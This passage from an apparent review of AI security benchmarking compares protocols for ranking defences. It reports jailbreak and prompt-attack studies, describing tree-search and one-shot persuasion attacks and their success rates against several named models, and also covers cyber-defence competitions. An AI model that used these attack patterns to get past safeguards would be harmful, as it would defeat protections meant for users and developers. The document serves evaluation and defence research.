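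Opus's weakness in this scenario persisted in a repeat with 60 battles per defender. Attackers won 30 against Opus, 6 against GPT-5.4 and 3 against Gemini. In another scenario, where an author tries to get a rejected conference paper accepted, they won none against Opus, 1 against GPT-5.4 and 26 against Gemini. The overall order therefore depends on how many scenarios of each type the benchmark includes.

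### A fixed attack set

Running the same list of attacks against every defence gives fairly repeatable results, because all the defences face identical cases.

The ranking of defences on a fixed list of attacks can change when the list changes. Developers can also train on a public list, which improves their ranking but may not help against other attacks. A fixed list is therefore useful for rechecking old vulnerabilities but is a poor way to choose between defences.

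### One standard adversary

A tester can use a single attacking program that reacts to events during the test, instead of a list of attacks. The CAGE challenges, a series of competitions in automated network defence, work this way. In CAGE Challenge 4, a team of five defending programs protects a simulated company network while a scripted attacker breaks into machines and disrupts services. The team loses points for the damage, so scores are negative and the best are closest to zero. The leading defenders aren't language models and the attacker doesn't learn, but the leaderboard has problems that could affect any agent benchmark.

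*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) audited the benchmark by rerunning KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders with public code and trained models. Over four runs of 100 episodes each, KEEP averaged −191.3 (95% interval −202.6 to −180.1) and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.3 (−140.6 to −122.1). Both intervals are about 20 points wide, but first and second place on the original leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart.

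Most of this noise comes from the defender's random choices. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, and the official test script fixes the random seed for the network but not for the defender. A 100-episode average for KEEP has a standard error of about 6.3 points. If the top two entries are equally noisy, the difference between them has a standard error of about 9 points. Even if the true gap were 4.65 points, a rerun would reverse their order about 30% of the time. Each entry would need roughly 1,500 episodes for the gap to be twice its standard error. CAGE Challenge 2 came closer, with 1,000 episodes per condition, three attackers and published confidence intervals.

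KEEP and H-MARL are far enough apart to rank. To see whether their order depends on the attacker, Rice and colleagues wrote a more damaging one called Wrecker, which takes control of machines faster and keeps returning to those it already holds. These are average scores over the same 100 simulated scenarios:

| Defender | Standard attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

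Losses are about six times as large against Wrecker as against the standard attacker, but the ranking of the two defenders doesn't change. KEEP loses 37% more than H-MARL against the standard attacker and 32% more against Wrecker.

The result under Wrecker is better evidence for this order than the result under the standard attacker. The simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a machine restored from a clean image, a penalty that the benchmark's published reward tables omit. Under the standard attacker, KEEP orders about twice as many restores as the other defender, and the extra penalties account for 40 of the 51 points between them. The other 11 points could be noise, since two runs of the same KEEP policy differed by up to 15. Under Wrecker, the penalty accounts for only about 33 of the 273 points between the defenders.

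This evidence still covers only one pair of defenders and two scripted attackers. None of the four teams that placed above KEEP released its code or trained model, so outsiders can't check whether the top of the leaderboard would stay in the same order.

Rice and colleagues also retrained KEEP with three random seeds, after repairing faults in its training program. The final scores were −317, −219 and −190, a spread of 127 points, compared with a 23-point interval for repeated runs of the released model. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have narrowed the spread. All three stayed behind H-MARL, but when teams' scores are closer, a leaderboard that tests one trained model per team may partly reflect luck in training.

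Changing a language model's instructions can have a similar effect. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling their defenders to trust the original task over later additions that contradict it. They ran the same attacking model on six scenarios, with 90 battles per defender in each condition. The attacker's success rate fell from 64% to 30% against Gemini, from 31% to 27% against GPT-5.4 and from 27% to 21% against Opus. Gemini had been 33 points behind GPT-5.4, but with the new paragraph it was only three points behind, a difference that could easily be chance. A ranking of models therefore depends partly on the instructions they were given.

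Rice and colleagues checked five published tables of CAGE 4 results and found that none gave enough information to compare its scores. They ask that future tables identify the exact trained model, the sampling method and seeds, the scoring rule and scenario, the attacker, and how the researchers counted actions. The sampling method alone can change a score substantially. KEEP scored −187 when it drew its actions at random from its learned probabilities, but −552 when it always took the most likely one.

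### The worst case over an ensemble

A tester can also run several attackers and rank each defence by the highest success rate any of them achieves against it. In the running example, D2 ranks first because its highest rate is 70%, compared with 80% for D1. Adding exact copies of A1 or A2 doesn't affect this order, and a new attack can reverse it only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time against D2 and more often against D2 than against D1.

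Copies of an attack do matter if the tester counts a case as broken whenever any attack breaks it, because each copy then acts as an extra attempt. Suppose each attempt against defence X has an independent 1% chance of success in every test case, while defence Y always fails in 10% of cases and never in the rest. With one attempt per case, attackers break X in 1% of cases and Y in 10%. With 11 attempts, they break X in 10.5% and Y still in 10%. With 100 attempts, they break X in 63%, while Y stays at 10%. The ranking therefore means little unless the tester states the number of attempts per case.

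*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the ranking of defences for image classifiers depends on the attacker's budget. The attacker alters an image so that the classifier mislabels it, and the budget is the largest alteration allowed. The standard benchmark fixes one budget and runs AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. The researchers varied the budget on 20 defences for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. When the budget limited the overall size of the alteration, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, which has larger images, the budget limited how much each pixel could change, and all ten defences moved at least two places.

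They propose ranking defences over all budgets at once. For each image, an ensemble of attacks searches for the smallest alteration that fools the defence. Let $\rho_f(\varepsilon)$ be the share of images that defence $f$ still labels correctly when alterations can be as large as $\varepsilon$. Let $\rho^*(\varepsilon)$ be the same share for an imaginary defence that does as well on every image as the best defence tested. The Defense Optimality Index is

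$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int \rho_f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}{\int \rho^*(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon}.$$

The denominator is the same for every defence, so adding a defence or a copy of one can rescale the scores but can't change the order of the other defences.

The order was also stable when the ensemble of attacks had more queries per image, where a query is one pass through the classifier. In six of eight combinations of dataset and measure of size, the order was identical at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. In the other two, only a few neighbours in the order tied or changed places.

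The type of alteration still matters. The best CIFAR-10 defence against small changes to every pixel ranked in the bottom half on the other three measures. The index also averages over budgets, so a developer who expects only small alterations should look at the small-budget part of the curve instead. All the attacks rely on gradients from the classifier's internals, so a defence that makes those gradients unhelpful may look better than it is.

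The method can also save work, because more queries can't make a defence look better. If a new defence does worse after 4,000 queries than the old one does after 12,000, the tester can reject it without finishing the test. Similarly, if an attacker breaks an AI agent's new defence in 30% of cases within ten attempts, and the old one in 20% within a hundred, then the new defence can't be better at a hundred attempts, apart from sampling error.

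### A fresh attacker for each defence

An ensemble may contain no attack suited to a new defence. To avoid this, the tester can freeze each defence and train a new attacker against it, with the same budget every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues train attackers against a frozen defender, first on single messages and then on longer conversations. Developers can't improve their ranking just by blocking known attacks, because the new attacker can look for others. When a developer updates a defence, the tester trains another attacker against it.

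Attackers with equal budgets can still differ in skill. Yin, Jin and colleagues' attackers beat GPT-5.6-Terra only after practising on easier models, so a tester who trained attackers only against Terra might rank it too high. Testers would reduce this risk by doing several training runs per defence and using the same practice targets in all of them.

The tester also has to decide whether to give attackers the same number of queries against every defence or the same amount of money to spend. Equal spending allows less probing of models that cost more per query. This may be realistic, but it means that a model's price affects its security ranking.

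### Three Claude models and two attackers

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, shows how hard it can be to compare defenders that faced different attackers. The study ran two kinds of jailbreak on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. In tree search, an attacking model writes several versions of a request, reads the replies and develops the most promising versions. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful:

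| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only replies | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three, so robustness improved with one release and fell with the next. The size of the fall depends on the attack. Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Opus 4.8 under tree search but much less robust under persuasion. On child-safety requests, robustness improved with both releases. Tree search succeeded 18.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, 10.2% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1.

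The ranking of Opus 4.8 relative to Fable 5.1 also depends on the judging rule. If two out of five judges are enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1. Fable 5 does best under every rule.

Much of Fable 5's lead under tree search comes from not replying. Counting only attempts that got a reply, it is nearly level with Opus 4.8. The lead is still real, because an attack that gets no reply has failed. The rate over all attempts is the right one for the deployed policy, provided the tester also checks how often the model refuses harmless requests. The rate over attempts that got a reply is useful for guessing what might happen if the developer made the model less cautious. *ACEA* (2026), which describes an arena for attackers and defences, similarly reports an additional defence rate that leaves out attacks the underlying model refused unaided.

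The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a more serious problem. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others, with a newer attacking model. The tree search also used a different model to score replies during the search. The measured fall in robustness therefore reflects changes in both the defender and the attacker.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates by a similar factor for both kinds of attack, and shouldn't have made Fable 5.1 look safer on child-safety requests. The child-safety result is good evidence that the models really differ. But a better writer might help persuasion more than tree search, because tree search can make up for a weak draft by trying again, while persuasion gets only one try. Franco also puts the gap under tree search at exactly zero when only replies count, but the study's figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco acknowledges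 that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but the study didn't include that test.

### What counts as a fair comparison

The results from Jain and colleagues show how much the choice of attacker can distort a ranking. Each cell covers 105 battles:

| Attack success rate | Opus attacking | GPT-5.4 attacking | Gemini attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus defending | 14.3% | 2.9% | 6.7% |
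| GPT-5.4 defending | 15.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini defending | 21.0% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Against each attacker in the table, Opus does at least as well as GPT-5.4. But if each company had tested its model with only the model itself as the attacker, Opus would have scored 14.3% and GPT-5.4 6.7%. GPT-5.4 would have looked twice as robust only because it faced a weaker attacker.

Testing every defence with the same attacker isn't always fair either. Attacks tend to work best against the model they were developed on, so an attacker developed on one defence puts that defence at a disadvantage.

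Timing can also distort rankings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public competition in which people attacked 22 models. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and the paper warns that this may have inflated its attack success rate. One plausible reason is that participants had already practised on the other models.

A tester can make rankings more stable by training the same number of attackers against each defence, with the same method and budget, and then running every attacker against every defence. Each defence then faces the same attackers, including some trained against it. The tester ranks the defences by the highest success rate any attacker achieves against each one, measured on fresh cases. The tester should remove near-copies of defences before training, because attackers trained on a copy are effectively extra attackers against the original.

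### Cross-play and the case for two numbers

The tester can also summarize a cross-play table with equilibrium weights, as in Nash averaging. These weights can change abruptly, so the resulting ranking may change when the table grows.

*CyberDual* (2026) proposes, but doesn't run, a cross-play arena for AI systems that review software changes. Every reviewer would check every valid attack from every attacker, and the organisers would fix the budgets and validity tests in advance. Attackers and reviewers would get separate scores, and the arena would also measure how often reviewers reject good changes. This would be fair in that all reviewers would see the same attacks. However, the arena would freeze each attack before review, so attackers couldn't respond to a particular reviewer.

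Any single score also hides whether a defence is mediocre against everything or good with one serious weakness. *Code-Space Response Oracles* includes an evaluation in repeated rock-paper-scissors that avoids this by using two numbers. Each match has 1,000 throws, and the opponents are 43 hand-written programs from old competitions. If $u(\pi, b)$ is the average result of player $\pi$ against program $b$, the two measures are

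$$\text{population return} = \frac{1}{43}\sum_b u(\pi, b), \qquad \text{within-population exploitability} = -\min_b u(\pi, b).$$

The first is the average result and the second is the loss to the worst opponent. An aggregate score subtracts the second from the first. These are some of the results that *Code-Space Response Oracles* lists, including some from earlier work:

| Player | Population return | Exploitability within the population | Aggregate score |
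|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with 70 billion parameters | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret-minimizing learner | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| AI-written programs, with refinement | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| AI-written programs, without refinement | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Q-learning, a standard learning method | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |

The two sets of AI-written programs have similar aggregate scores, but the unrefined ones lose about twice as much to the opponent that beats them most heavily. Q-learning is the hardest to exploit, but it gains nothing from weak opponents, much as random play would. The language model is the better choice against varied opponents, though the regret-minimizing learner might be preferable against a well-prepared one.

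Reporting both numbers lets users make that choice. If one player is better on both, it is better whatever weight the user gives each. For defences, the equivalent numbers are the average attack success rate over the expected mix of attacks and the highest rate for any single attack. In both settings, an untested opponent could still do more damage.

### Open competitions

In an open competition, people from many organisations attack the same systems and try ideas the tester might never have had. Repeating the competition could show whether its rankings last, but recent competitions haven't tested this properly.

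*RedTWIZ* (2025) describes one attacking team's progress through three tournaments of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge. Its attack success rate rose from 27.8% to 34.9%, the second-highest in that tournament, then fell to 12.3%. The team changed its system before each tournament, and the defenders also adapted. The fall suggests that the defenders improved more than this attacker, but it doesn't show which defences would have kept their rank against the earlier attacks.

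In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams built systems that find and repair software vulnerabilities. The rules changed between rounds, so the rankings from the semifinal and the final measure different things. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the challenge, a system in the semifinal had to prove a vulnerability itself to get credit for repairing it. This penalized systems that were good at repairing but bad at finding. In the final, the organisers checked repairs against the proofs from all the teams, which is a much better test of a repair.

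Jain and colleagues ran a competition in March and April 2026 in which 21 attacking and 20 defending systems all used the same language model, gpt-oss-20b. Two final rounds, two days apart, produced 18,422 battles. The published security results combine both rounds, so they don't show whether the defenders' ranking changed between rounds.

The competition's results show how much a ranking can depend on scoring. The defender with the lowest attack success rate, 5.7%, crashed, timed out or returned an error in about half its battles. The main analysis excludes those battles, but the original scoring counted them as wins for the attacker, which raises the rate to 53%, the worst of all the defenders. *Securing Agents in the Wild* (Jain), a talk by the organiser about the competition, adds that simple automatic judges often mistake safe refusals for successful attacks.

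Prizes also affect what attackers look for. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. This probably encouraged some participants to shorten known attacks instead of looking for new ones.

Organisers could test whether rankings last by entering unchanged copies of earlier attackers and defenders in each new round. If one old defence then fell behind another, the change must have come from the new attackers or from noise. The old attackers would show whether a new defence was better than earlier ones or had just met weaker opponents.

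### Costs and trade-offs

The table below gives a rough judgment of each protocol. The run counts assume ten defences, 500 test cases and one attempt per case, with ten attackers in the ensemble and in cross-play:

| Protocol | Repeated sampling | Added copies | New attackers | Larger budgets | Retrained defenders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Good | Poor | Poor | Not tested | Poor if developers train on the list | 5,000 runs |
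| One standard adversary | Good with enough runs | Good, except for copied test cases | Poor | Good only if tested at several budgets | Fair | 5,000 runs |
| Worst case over an ensemble | Fair, because luck can raise the maximum | Good if the number of attempts is fixed | Fair | Good if the tester reports the whole curve | Fair | 50,000 runs |
| Fresh attacker for each defence | Poor with one training run each | Good | Fair | Good if training budgets also vary | Good | 5,000 runs and ten training runs |
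| Cross-play with equilibrium weights | Poor near ties | Good if the equilibrium is unique | Poor | Needs a new table for each budget | Poor, because the weights can change | 50,000 runs |
| Repeated open competition | Fair | Poor unless organisers remove duplicates | Good | Hard to control | Fair if old entries stay in | Many runs, prizes and months of work |

More attempts per case quickly increase the number of runs. With 15 attempts per case, the ensemble would need up to 750,000 runs. Testing three independently trained copies of each defence would triple that number. Franco abandoned one type of attack on Fable 5.1 because of the cost. DARPA's challenge took two years and involved more than 100 organisations.

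Small differences between defenders take especially long to measure. Jain and colleagues' 945 battles took about 104 hours and about 26,000 calls to language models. That was enough to show that Gemini did worse than the other two overall, but not to separate Opus at 7.9% from GPT-5.4 at 9.5%. Making that gap twice its standard error would take about 2,500 battles per defender instead of 315, or more than 800 hours for all three.

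A developer with limited resources can start with a fixed set and an ensemble that is inexpensive to run, and reject any defence that does worse on these than the current defence does on a stronger test. The developer then needs fresh attackers only for the few defences that remain. If two of those score within a couple of points of each other, the choice should probably depend on which one lets the agent complete more of its users' tasks.
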